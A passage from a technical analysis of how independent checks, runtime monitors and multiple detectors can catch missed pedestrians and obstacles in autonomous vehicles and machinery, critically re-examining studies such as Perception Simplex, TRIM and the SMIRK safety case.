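The last row uses a rule of thumb from Bansal and colleagues that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth, here from 100 m to 10 m. Dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 1 m. The lowest beam meets the road farther away than that, so the proof does not guarantee safety at any speed.

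These speeds apply only to stationary obstacles at least 0.75 m high with a clear line of sight, so they do not cover a person lying in the road. The earlier limit of 24 km/h still applies when passing a place where a child might run out from hiding.

### When the check overrides the driving software

Each time either list of obstacles changes, the override compares the two lists:

1. It takes each obstacle that the lidar check has found.
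2. If the driving software has also detected it, the override does nothing about that obstacle.
3. If not, the override calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop.
4. If they could, it applies the emergency brake.

The override represents an obstacle as a line across the road at the obstacle's nearest point. To decide whether the software has detected the obstacle, it measures how much of that line the software's boxes cover, instead of using ordinary IoU. A box around only the visible part of a person can therefore count as a detection, as long as its distance is right.

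A crash in the driving software must not disable the check. Bansal and colleagues propose running the two on separate computers or processor cores, or under software that isolates them. They also require the system to monitor the constraints while driving, so that it can respond when conditions such as fog invalidate the guarantee.

Step 2 limits what the override can correct. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the software misses it, the override brakes. Once the software detects the deer, the override releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving or stopping in traffic, and the check cannot determine which is better.

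The same rule would probably have made the override useless in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software detected an object but predicted its path wrongly. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* still lists that crash among four fatal ones that motivate the design. The design is better suited to the other three crashes, in which the software failed to detect a truck, a crash barrier and a white semi-trailer.

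### Tests on recordings and with injected faults

Bansal and colleagues ran the lidar check on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted frame by frame. Of these, 93,030 were far enough away to satisfy the third constraint, and 7,565 of those posed a risk of collision. The check had to cover at least 75 per cent of an obstacle's line and could overestimate its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5 per cent.

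An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and flagged 163 possible misses. The team examined the flagged cases by hand and found no actual misses. It attributed 153 of them to labels larger than the real object. The other ten were all of one vehicle in consecutive frames, where the check had split the vehicle into two boxes.

This result agrees with the proof, but it is weak evidence about the miss rate. The designers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and if each of the 16 scenes counts as one trial, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is 17 per cent. The test also measured only misses, not how often the check would brake unnecessarily.

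In simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle at eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from ten starting distances between 10 and 100 m. The driving software was Apollo, an open system from the Chinese company Baidu. Each combination of speed and distance was run ten times under each of three arrangements, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first, the software drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, as a best case. In the third, the stationary vehicle was deleted from the software's detections, leaving the check to respond.

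Below 17.71 m/s, the check gave the same outcomes as braking from the start. Some collisions were unavoidable even with braking from the start. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop, so it hits a vehicle 10 m away. Above 17.71 m/s, the check allowed more collisions than braking from the start did. It still stopped the car in some of these runs, partly because false detections had already made the car brake.

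The result shows that the override worked in one simulator for one kind of obstacle, a stationary vehicle, which is easy for lidar to detect. The test did not include pedestrians walking out from behind other objects.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop for obstacles that are close to the car's path but not in it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops by letting the driving software exchange information with the safety layer, which contains the lidar check.

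The safety layer sends the software any constraints that a proposed action would break, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and the software plans again. If the new plan passes the safety layer's test, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. The proof of safety is that every action the car can take either has passed the test or is the safety layer's own safe action. This assumes that the test never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available.

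The safety layer uses the software's learned lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane. The safety layer ignores anything further away.

Safety standards normally forbid a proven component from relying on an unproven one. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for outputs that neither feed into the software's obstacle detector nor depend on it. They exclude outputs that feed into the detector because a faulty one could make the detector miss an obstacle and also corrupt the check meant to catch that miss. They leave outputs computed from the detector's results to future work.

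They prove that a missed obstacle alone still cannot cause a collision if lane detection is correct. If both fail, the chance of unsafe behaviour depends on how likely each fault is to spread:

| Design | Chance of unsafe behaviour when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 90% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 70% |

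Here f₁ is the chance that a lane fault makes the car drive unsafely, f₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ is the chance that a lane fault disables the check. The invented example sets them to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the added risk lies outside the original guarantee, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They are right about the formal guarantee, but the older design would have braked for some obstacles that the newer one assigns to the wrong lane. Their definition of independence also allows lane and obstacle detection to share sensors, so glare could break both at once. This makes the case in the table more common than it would be if the two failures were unrelated.

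They tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator with a stationary obstacle that the software had missed, in ten runs per design and position:

| Result | Software alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
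| Obstacle near the lane: average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Lane information prevented many needless stops without adding a collision. With only ten runs, however, seven completed routes are compatible with a true completion rate between 35 and 93 per cent. The car completed no routes with an obstacle in its lane because each test ended when the car stopped.

The other link needed different software, because the first driving network could not accept constraints. In a second simulator, the car replanned early enough to complete 29 of 39 runs. The team has not yet tested the two links together. Overlapping teams of researchers produced the evidence for both Simplex designs, nearly all of it in simulation.

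The lane rule would need to change for children near the road. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. A child who runs in from the side crosses the lane line 0.85 m from the car's path and reaches that path 0.38 seconds later. If the car waits until the child crosses the line to brake, the time left at 20 km/h on a dry road falls from 0.37 to 0.07 seconds. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes stationary obstacles. The tests also took lidar measurements only twice a second, so the wait for a measurement could be up to half a second, twice the deadline in the specimen requirement.

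### Alerting on either channel or on both

The benefit of a check depends on how the engineer combines it with the detector. Suppose the camera channel misses 10 per cent of encounters and the lidar check misses 5 per cent, and their failures are independent. If either channel can raise the alert, the system fails only when both miss:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent

If both channels must agree, the system fails when either misses:

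1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 per cent

The same two sensors can thus make the system twenty times as reliable as the camera alone, or less reliable than the camera alone.

Suppose that something blocks both channels in 4 per cent of encounters, while their overall miss rates stay at 10 and 5 per cent. Of the remaining encounters, the camera misses 6.25 per cent and the lidar 1.04 per cent. Both miss by coincidence in 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.0104, or 0.06 per cent, of all encounters. The either-channel system therefore misses about 4.1 per cent, eight times as many as if the failures were independent, and nearly all of those misses come from the shared blockage. The system that requires agreement misses 10.9 per cent.

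False alarms respond in the opposite way. Suppose the camera channel raises one false alarm per 100 hours and the check raises two, each lasting one second. If either channel can trigger the alert, the system raises about three per 100 hours. If both must agree, two independent false alarms have to overlap in time, which happens at this rate:

0.01 × 0.02 × 2/3,600 ≈ 0.0000001 per hour

That is one false alarm in about 9 million hours. The camera and the check can also raise false alarms from the same cause, such as a sheet of cardboard blowing across the road. If one in 100 of the camera's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the check, the rate rises to one in 10,000 hours, which is the limit in the specimen requirement.

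| Arrangement | Misses, independent | Misses, 4% blocked together | False alarms, independent | False alarms, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 10% | 1 per 100 h | 1 per 100 h |
| Check alone | 5% | 5% | 2 per 100 h | 2 per 100 h |
| Either | 0.5% | 4.1% | 3 per 100 h | 3 per 100 h |
| Both | 14.5% | 10.9% | 1 per 9 million h | 1 per 10,000 h |

In Perception Simplex, the check can trigger braking for an obstacle the learned detector missed, so all of the check's false alarms count against the limit. At ten lidar scans a second, a limit of one needless braking in 10,000 hours allows one in 360 million scans. That will be hard to meet with fixed rules, because steam, tall grass, a low branch or a plastic bag can all return laser light. Waiting for a second scan would remove some of these false alarms but would add 0.1 seconds, which is 40% of the 0.25-second deadline.

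### Failures that affect both channels

A parked van that hides a child from a camera also hides the child from a lidar beside it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* leaves out fully hidden obstacles on the grounds that a car that avoids the object in front also avoids anything behind it. That holds for the paper's example, a wall between two directions of traffic, but a child can come out from behind a van. Because the van blocks both sensors, this is a common-cause failure, and improving either channel's software cannot remove it.

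Moving a sensor can help, as with the second camera on a building site. A sensor at the front corner of the car can see past the end of a van sooner than one on the roof.

Some other shared causes of failure are easier to overlook. Both channels may depend on the same power supply, clock or speed signal, and mud thrown up by a truck can cover both sensors. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a tool that searches for sensor faults that make a car drive unsafely. They applied it to Apollo, which combines several sensors, and repeated some of the tests on a real vehicle. An engineer can run a similar test by listing everything the two channels share and disabling each item in turn.

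To estimate the combined system's miss rate, the tester has to run both channels in the same encounters and count how often both miss. Multiplying their separately measured miss rates does not give a valid estimate. By the 3/n rule given earlier, supporting a joint miss rate of 0.5 per cent takes 600 independent encounters without a joint miss. These encounters must include parked vans.

A non-learned check can also account for areas hidden from the sensors. Phan, Grosu and colleagues designed a Simplex system for mobile robots with blind spots. The system uses the robot's limited measurements to calculate an area that is certain to contain every nearby obstacle point, though much of that area may be empty. Similarly, a car that follows the speed limit for hiding places described earlier treats the space behind a parked van as occupied.

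## Using a second learned model as a check

A geometric check cannot recognise a person, and many site cameras have no lidar beside them. A second neural network can fill some of these gaps, either as a learned monitor that predicts when the detector is missing something or as another detector whose boxes the system combines with the first one's. Either is less useful the more often it fails in the same cases as the original detector.

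### A monitor trained on the detector's misses

Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor called Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, which compares two descriptions of the same image:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor copies the feature maps from its three grids.
2. DINO, a general-purpose network that learned from unlabelled images, reduces the image to 768 numbers that describe the whole scene.
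3. Small added networks convert each description into a list of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor measures how closely the two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b)/(|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. The monitor accepts an image if the similarity is above 0.843, which means an angle of less than about 33 degrees, so it would flag an image with a similarity of 0.8.

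The training labels come from the detector's results. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses any labelled person in it, and safe otherwise. Training adjusts only the added networks, making the lists similar for safe images and different for unsafe ones. The training data were 64,115 COCO images containing people, with a tenth set aside for choosing the threshold. YOLOv8 had already been trained on these images, so it probably missed fewer people in them than it would in new ones.

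The test used 2,693 other COCO images, with the threshold set to flag about 5 per cent of safe images by mistake. YOLOv8 missed 15.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 35.7 per cent in all the images, a relative drop of 56.6 per cent.

The same figures give a lower limit for the share of misses caught, which is different from that drop. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 of the 10,777 people and missed 3,847. Recall in the accepted images was 84.5 per cent, so even if all 6,930 were in those images, they contained at most 1,271 misses. The flagged images therefore contained at least 2,576 misses, or 67 per cent of the total.

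A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is low for a benchmark but high for a camera, because at 30 frames a second it means 1.5 false flags per second. Every test image contained at least one person, so the result does not show how often the monitor would flag an empty street.

### Missed people in familiar scenes

Many older monitors check for unfamiliar images rather than for signs of the model's own errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their example of the older kind, for a system that finds runways, measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and flags the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. A monitor of this kind would probably not flag an image of a half-hidden child on a sunny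 street, because the street looks ordinary.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested three methods that measure how unfamiliar YOLOv8's internal features are. These methods raised recall among accepted images to only 65.1–65.5 per cent. The comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from labelled failures, while the other methods learned only from safe images. A network that used the same failure labels but only DINO's description reached 69.1 per cent. An ordinary classifier that used both networks' descriptions instead of the angle reached 83.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from combining the two networks.

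On unusual images, the advantage shrank. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised recall from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, and on sketches one older method did better. Zimmermann and colleagues expect the two lists to differ when an image is unlike anything in training, so that the monitor flags it by default. Yet on pictures of tattoos, YOLOv8 found only 11.9 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim a recall of about 85 per cent on both familiar and new kinds of image, but their results average 34.2 per cent on the new kinds.

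### A harder test on street data

Results on driving data are much weaker. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar object detector. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four measurements and predicts whether the detector is missing any road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, and the detector missed at least one such road user in 918 of them.

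| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80 per cent setting, the monitor flags about 734 frames that contain a miss and 2,560 that don't. Only 22 per cent of its flags are correct, compared with 15 per cent if it flagged frames at random. Dario and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by its safety gain (dangerous images rejected), residual hazard (dangerous images accepted) and availability cost (safe images rejected). For this monitor, these are 122, 31 and 425 per 1,000 frames.

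One way to compare monitors is to measure how often they rate a random frame with a miss as riskier than a random frame without one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. TRIM scored 70.4 per cent, and a version using only one measurement scored 68.6 per cent. The COCO monitor scored 92.9 per cent, but on a different detector and an easier mix of images, since COCO contains both close portraits and dense crowds.

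The detector's own confidence was misleading in this test. A monitor that treated low confidence scores as a warning sign got 43.6 per cent, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so at least one with a high score. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining their monitor with other sources of evidence rather than raising an alarm on its output alone.

### What to do when the monitor fires

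A flag from either monitor means the detector is probably missing someone, but it does not show where. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest bringing the vehicle to a safe stop or asking a human operator. An excavator could halt until its driver has looked around, a car in traffic could slow down, and a video alarm could show the flagged image to a guard.

Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds to slow a car from 30 to 20 km/h, but the running child in the earlier example reaches the car's path in 0.68 seconds. The flag would therefore have to come before the child appears, for instance because the detector is already missing people on a crowded pavement. TRIM's four measurements span 1.5 seconds at the dataset's rate of two per second, so most of that history would come from before the child appeared.

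The COCO monitor also has to run DINO alongside YOLOv8. Zimmermann and colleagues describe this as a significant overhead and suggest checking only some of the frames. Checking every tenth frame would leave up to a third of a second between checks, which is longer than the 0.25-second deadline in the specimen requirement.

Frequent flags also weaken the case for a monitor. At its 80 per cent setting, TRIM flags 55 per cent of all frames. An operator who slows down for every flag could get more protection by driving slowly all the time, with little extra delay.

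Engineers can also use a monitor after the event to select recorded images for people to label. A false flag then takes up only a few seconds of an annotator's time, and the misses the monitor finds can be used in the next round of training.

### Combining several detectors

The other design borrows N-version programming from software engineering, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote. Its known weakness is that separate versions often fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 versions written by AI coding agents on a million inputs and found many shared failures, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three.

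In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose two measures for systems that combine several detectors. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. Both are averages over the test images.

In their example, an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two models both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. An older version of the measures counts whole images and gives zero for both, because neither model got everything right.

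Coverage is the upper limit on how often the combined system can be right under any voting rule, because no vote can recover an object that every model gets wrong. Certainty is the lower limit under any sensible rule, since such a rule never overturns a correct unanimous result.

The system usually can't reach the upper limit. The measures also count false positives as objects, and a model gets one right by not reporting it. Suppose one of the two models also reports a litter bin as a person. Coverage over the four objects is then 3/4, and certainty is 1/4. If one model's detection is enough, the system finds the person and the bicycle but also reports the bin, so it gets two of the four right. If both models must agree, it rejects the bin but misses the bicycle, and again gets two right. Reaching 3/4 would require a rule that picks the correct model whenever the two disagree.

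### Different models or different cameras

Nagao and Machida tested both ways of adding variety in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one test, they ran the small YOLOv8n model on images from up to five cameras mounted 0.3 m apart across the front of a car. In the other, they ran up to five different models on images from the central camera. Each camera took 2,000 images.

| Number combined | Coverage, cameras | Certainty, cameras | Coverage, models | Certainty, models |
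|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Two different models covered as many objects as five cameras running the same model, but better coverage did not always improve average precision (AP). With five cameras, AP fell from 0.522 to 0.387 when one camera's detection was enough, and to 0.308 when all five had to agree. The best combination of different models used four and required at least half to agree. Its AP was 0.609, only slightly above the best single model's 0.588.

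The test penalizes the extra cameras because it scored them against the objects in the central camera's view. Moving the camera from the earlier examples 0.3 m sideways shifts a person 10 m away by 30 pixels, more than half the body's width. A real system could convert the boxes to positions on the road before comparing them. The cameras were also too close together to see round a parked van, so we can infer little from the result about a second camera on the far side of a building site.

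The published figures can also be used to check whether two models' errors are independent. The share of objects that both models get wrong is 1 − coverage, and the share that at least one gets wrong is 1 − certainty. These shares add up to the sum of the models' separate error rates, which for YOLOv8n and RT-DETR is about 37 per cent, an average of 18.5 per cent each. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 0.185², or 3.4 per cent, of objects, but both are wrong on 9.6 per cent.

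| Pair | Both wrong | Compared with independent errors | Errors with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on two cameras | 15.5% | 4.1 times | 67% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 4.1 times | 63% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 2.8 times | 35% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 1.8 times | 22% |

The last column gives the number of objects that both models get wrong as a share of those that at least one gets wrong. A system that watches for disagreement would receive no warning about these shared errors. By this measure, pairing two generations of YOLO adds little more variety than running the same model on a second camera. FCOS and SSD share the fewest errors, but they disagree about one object in four, which is far too often to treat every disagreement as an emergency.

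These results come from one simulated town and are not separated by occlusion level. Misses alone are probably more closely linked between models than the errors in the table, which include false positives that often come from only one model.

### Five detectors and a partly hidden stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors agree when objects are partly hidden, in work for NIST, the US standards institute. They ran five detectors on the same camera images as a car approached a stop sign. At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores, using the standard deviation as a proxy for uncertainty. They required a mean confidence of at least 0.75 before the car reached its stopping distance.

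If three models score 0.9 and two score zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which indicates uncertainty. If all five score zero, the standard deviation is zero, the same as when all five score 0.9. A low standard deviation is therefore of little use unless the mean is also high.

In two real drives, a person standing in front of the sign partly hid it. At 10 mph (16 km/h), the mean passed 0.75 at about 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At about 10 m, it fell from 0.85 to 0.15 and the spread widened sharply. The mean recovered at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A monitor checking for disagreement would have flagged the drop.

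At 25 mph (40 km/h), the mean stayed near zero from 39 m to the stopping distance of 19 m. The spread was also near zero because all five detectors missed the sign. The mean didn't pass 0.75 until about 13 m, roughly half a second too late at that speed. A monitor that measured disagreement between the detectors would have given no warning when one was most useful.

The simulations produced the same pattern. With a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign in clear weather, the mean was effectively zero at the stopping distance for 30 mph.

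Vassilev and colleagues report only these two real drives, and the driver slowed to about 5 mph during the first, so the results do not show that speed caused the difference. They also set every score below 0.20 to zero, so five weak detections scoring 0.19 each would have looked like complete agreement that there was no sign. All five models were trained on COCO and came from only two broad families, YOLO and DETR, so they were less varied than one might expect of five models.

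### What agreement is worth

When two different detectors both report a person in the same place, a false positive is less likely, but someone may still be in the road when neither reports anyone. Suppose each detector misses 30 per cent of half-hidden people and both miss the same person in 25 per cent of cases. The second detector then misses 83 per cent of the people the first one misses, compared with 30 per cent if their errors were independent. A second negative result therefore adds very little reassurance.

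Models also tend to make errors together on data other than images. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two triage models on 82,332 cases. Both models were wrong on the same case 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and they agreed in 57 per cent of the cases the combined system got wrong.

A second detector is more likely to help if it has a different design, different training data and, where possible, a view from another position. It helps most when the system accepts a detection from either model and can tolerate the extra false alarms. A monitor is worth having when responding to a flag causes little disruption, such as slowing down or showing an image to a guard.

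In the hardest group of the specimen results, the system missed 9 of 150 encounters. If a monitor flagged six of these early enough for the car to slow down and avoid harm, three would remain. The upper limit on the miss rate would then be about 5 per cent, well above the permitted 1 per cent. The operator could add the monitor but would still have to keep the 14 km/h speed limit at night.

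## Deciding whether a learned detection may trigger an alert alone

Whatever monitors or extra sensors a system has, an engineer must decide what a detection may trigger when nothing else confirms it. The same detection of a person can switch on a light, sound a buzzer, brake a car, stop a machine or bring armed police, and the consequences of an error differ greatly between these responses.

### What each error costs

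A Swedish research project built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for a driving simulator, to publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates the system's two main hazards by how severe the harm could be and how well the driver could prevent it. Missing a pedestrian has very high severity, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking has slightly lower severity, though it can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

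Those ratings assume an attentive driver. In a driverless car, no one can brake when the detector misses an object, so the same detector needs a much lower miss rate.

A false alert does almost no harm if it is only a light on a display, because the driver just glances at it. An audible warning interrupts the driver, and people who hear too many false ones stop responding. With either kind of alert, a missed detection leaves people no worse off than without the system, as long as they still look for hazards themselves.

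Stopping a machine usually delays work. Suppose 20 forklifts each work eight hours a day and the detector causes one needless stop per 100 forklift-hours. That makes 1.6 stops a day. If each stop lasts two minutes, the site loses about three minutes of work a day. This false-alarm rate is 100 times the limit in the specimen braking requirement, yet a warehouse could accept it. The engineer must still check that a sudden stop does not tip the load, and that drivers don't switch the system off.

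A missed detection matters far more if the detector replaces a guard than if it adds to one. If a light curtain already stops the machine, a detector that also watches the approach can only help, but if the site removes the light curtain because it has a detector, any miss can lead to an injury.

A call to armed police is the hardest case, because someone the detector wrongly identifies can't cancel the response and may be shot.

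### The case for an independent check

Nobody can yet prove that a large detector will find every person it should. Bansal and colleagues note that existing methods for proving properties of neural networks need too much computation for the large networks in driving software. They also cite work in which changing a single pixel drastically changed a network's output.

Testing can replace proof only if it covers enough encounters. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) say that matching an average human driver in Germany would require fewer than 0.00001 accidents per hour. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure takes about 300,000 hours without an accident. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running ten hours a day would reach that total in a month, but it would expose the public to an unproven system in the meantime.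 Popov and colleagues therefore want some confidence from other sources before deployment. They also cite the common practice of starting with a few vehicles and adding more if nothing unexpected happens.

A geometric check provides some of that confidence and guards against some of the worst failures, such as driving at speed into the side of a truck.

This is a strong case for adding a second way to trigger the brakes, although it does not cover a child hidden behind a van, and the second trigger would cause needless stops.

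### The case for acting on the detector alone

A supplementary warning can save people even if it often fails. If a driver misses 5 per cent of hazards, a detector misses 20 per cent, and their failures are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. Requiring a second sensor to agree would block some correct warnings to prevent false alarms that might take the driver only a glance to dismiss.

The benefit disappears if drivers come to rely on the warning. If the driver in the example looks up less often and misses 25 per cent of hazards, the driver and warning system together miss 5 per cent, the same as the driver alone did before. A claim that a warning can only help therefore needs evidence from people who have used it for some time.

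A check with the power to veto also adds its own misses, as the earlier two-channel example showed.

Fixed rules also cannot identify a child who is about to run. In laser scanner data, a child standing 1.5 m from the car's path may look much like a bollard. The car would brake for everyone on the pavement if its rule allowed for the worst movement, but would react too late if the rule assumed people stay still. A learned system can at least tell the child from the bollard, so the car can slow down before the child runs. The detector can reasonably trigger slight slowing alone, because a false detection would then do little harm.

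Finally, supporters of this position judge safety by whether the complete system prevents harm. In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to brake in time. A proof that one component works would not have revealed that fault, so supporters would rather spend the effort on testing whole encounters.

These arguments justify warnings and gentle slowing based on the learned detector alone. They are weaker for hard braking in a vehicle without a driver, where there is no backup if the detector misses an object and the tests must cover rare situations.

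### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Car makers also disagree about whether to use lidar and radar alongside cameras. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said at a company event in April 2019 that anyone relying on lidar was doomed. In a post on X in August 2025, he argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car must choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict with those from the cameras. Waymo, which takes the opposite view, announced in August 2024 that its sixth-generation vehicle had 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, which have overlapping fields of view and work day and night and in a range of weather.

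Musk is right that disagreement between the radar and the camera creates a problem, because someone has to write the rule that resolves it. But removing the radar only hides the disagreement. If the camera channel misses a truck, a car with no other sensor has no other data to show that the truck is there. A rule that brakes when either channel reports a solid object on a collision course resolves the conflict but causes more false alarms, which tests can measure.

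Many systems also pass lidar measurements to a neural network, so adding lidar does not by itself provide a check that works without learning. A buyer should ask which sensors a car has and whether any can trigger the brakes without a learned component.

### SMIRK and the cost of a veto

SMIRK requires several components to agree before it brakes. The process runs in this order:

1. The radar finds an object that would collide with the car within four seconds if both kept their present speed and direction.
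2. A YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. A learned anomaly check decides whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of fixed rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The anomaly check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the detector wasn't trained on similar images. If the check rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

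Here is what the check did on the independent test images, compared with the limits the developers set:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Misses, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and the check brought it well below that limit. But within 80 m, the check removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, about nine for every false positive removed. For people cut off by the edge of the image, the miss rate rose from 16 to 22 per cent.

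Nearly all the added misses were of one of the three human figures in the test images, a male construction worker. The other two were a woman in business clothes and a child. With the check, missed images of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, those of the woman from 74 to 87, and those of the child from 4,126 to 4,329. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the check probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar.

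The published totals also imply that the system missed the worker in more than 8 per cent of his close-range images, which is above the 7 per cent limit. It missed people within 50 m in 2,927 images. At most 336 of those show the woman or child, so at least 2,591 show the worker. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* nevertheless concludes that the system meets every requirement. The failure does not show in the average, although a road worker is one of the people such a system most needs to detect.

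The complete system did better in simulated drives. It started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 m from the car. The system correctly did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with cubes, cones and similar shapes. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence limits are 11 per cent for the rate of failing to brake and 21 per cent for the rate of braking needlessly. The team also repeated the scenarios with speeds and distances changed by up to 10 per cent, but these runs are so similar that they add little independent evidence.

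SMIRK's safety case covers an otherwise empty country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no parked cars that could hide them. SMIRK switches off its anomaly check within 10 m because the check's results there were unreliable, so the check would not block braking for a child who stepped out 4 m away. However, SMIRK uses the camera only after the radar has predicted a collision, so the radar could also cause misses.

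The developers say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. It is valuable for its published evidence, which follows AMLAS, a University of York method with 34 required items. An outsider can use the results to find a problem that the conclusion overlooks. A buyer should ask a supplier for the same detail, including misses for each kind of person with the check on and off.

### Whether driving decisions matter more than detection

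Popov and colleagues tried to calculate which failures contribute most to accidents. In their model, a car is driving at high or low speed, on open road or at an intersection, and with or without a hazard that requires braking. They took the rates of switching between these states from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the car detects it at once, detects it late or misses it, and the driving policy (the software that chooses the car's response) may also fail.

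When the driving policy was perfect and detection missed 1 hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was 0.1 per cent. When detection was perfect and the driving policy failed at a rate of 0.00001 per hour during hazards, the chance was 1.2 per cent. A further study varied both kinds of failure in ten combinations. The results fell into two groups, one for each failure rate of the driving policy, and the other settings made almost no difference within each group. Popov and colleagues concluded that the driving policy's failure rate was the dominant factor.

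That result depends on the model treating late detections as nearly harmless. In the ten combinations, the car always notices an overlooked hazard, after 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average, and no accident can happen before then. Afterwards, the driving policy fails at a rate of at most 0.001 per hour, so a hazard that lasts another six seconds leads to an accident in fewer than two in a million cases. But for the child who runs out 1.5 m from the car's path, a 0.8-second delay would nearly always mean a collision if the car arrived at the same time.

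A small change to this assumption reverses the ranking. The driving data imply at least 50 braking events an hour, or about 455,000 in 9,100 hours. If the car misses 1 in 10,000, it misses about 45. If one in 1,000 of those misses causes an accident, the chance of an accident is about 4.5 per cent, compared with a little over 3 per cent from the driving policy's failures at the higher of the two rates.

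The comparison has other limits. The group with the worse driving policy also had the higher miss probability, so the gap between the groups cannot be attributed to either factor alone. The model covers only crashes between four-wheeled vehicles. In the combined study, its miss probabilities never exceed 1 in 10,000, which Popov and colleagues call very optimistic. They also say in their discussion that overlooked hazards significantly affect safety.

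The model helps divide a safety target between components and gives a reason to test the response as thoroughly as the detection, but it cannot justify using a weak detector on a street with parked cars.

### What standards and machinery law require

Bansal and colleagues state that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using learned information that nobody can verify. They cite ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, and DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, but name no clause in either. Later they make the weaker claim that designers traditionally avoid such inputs.

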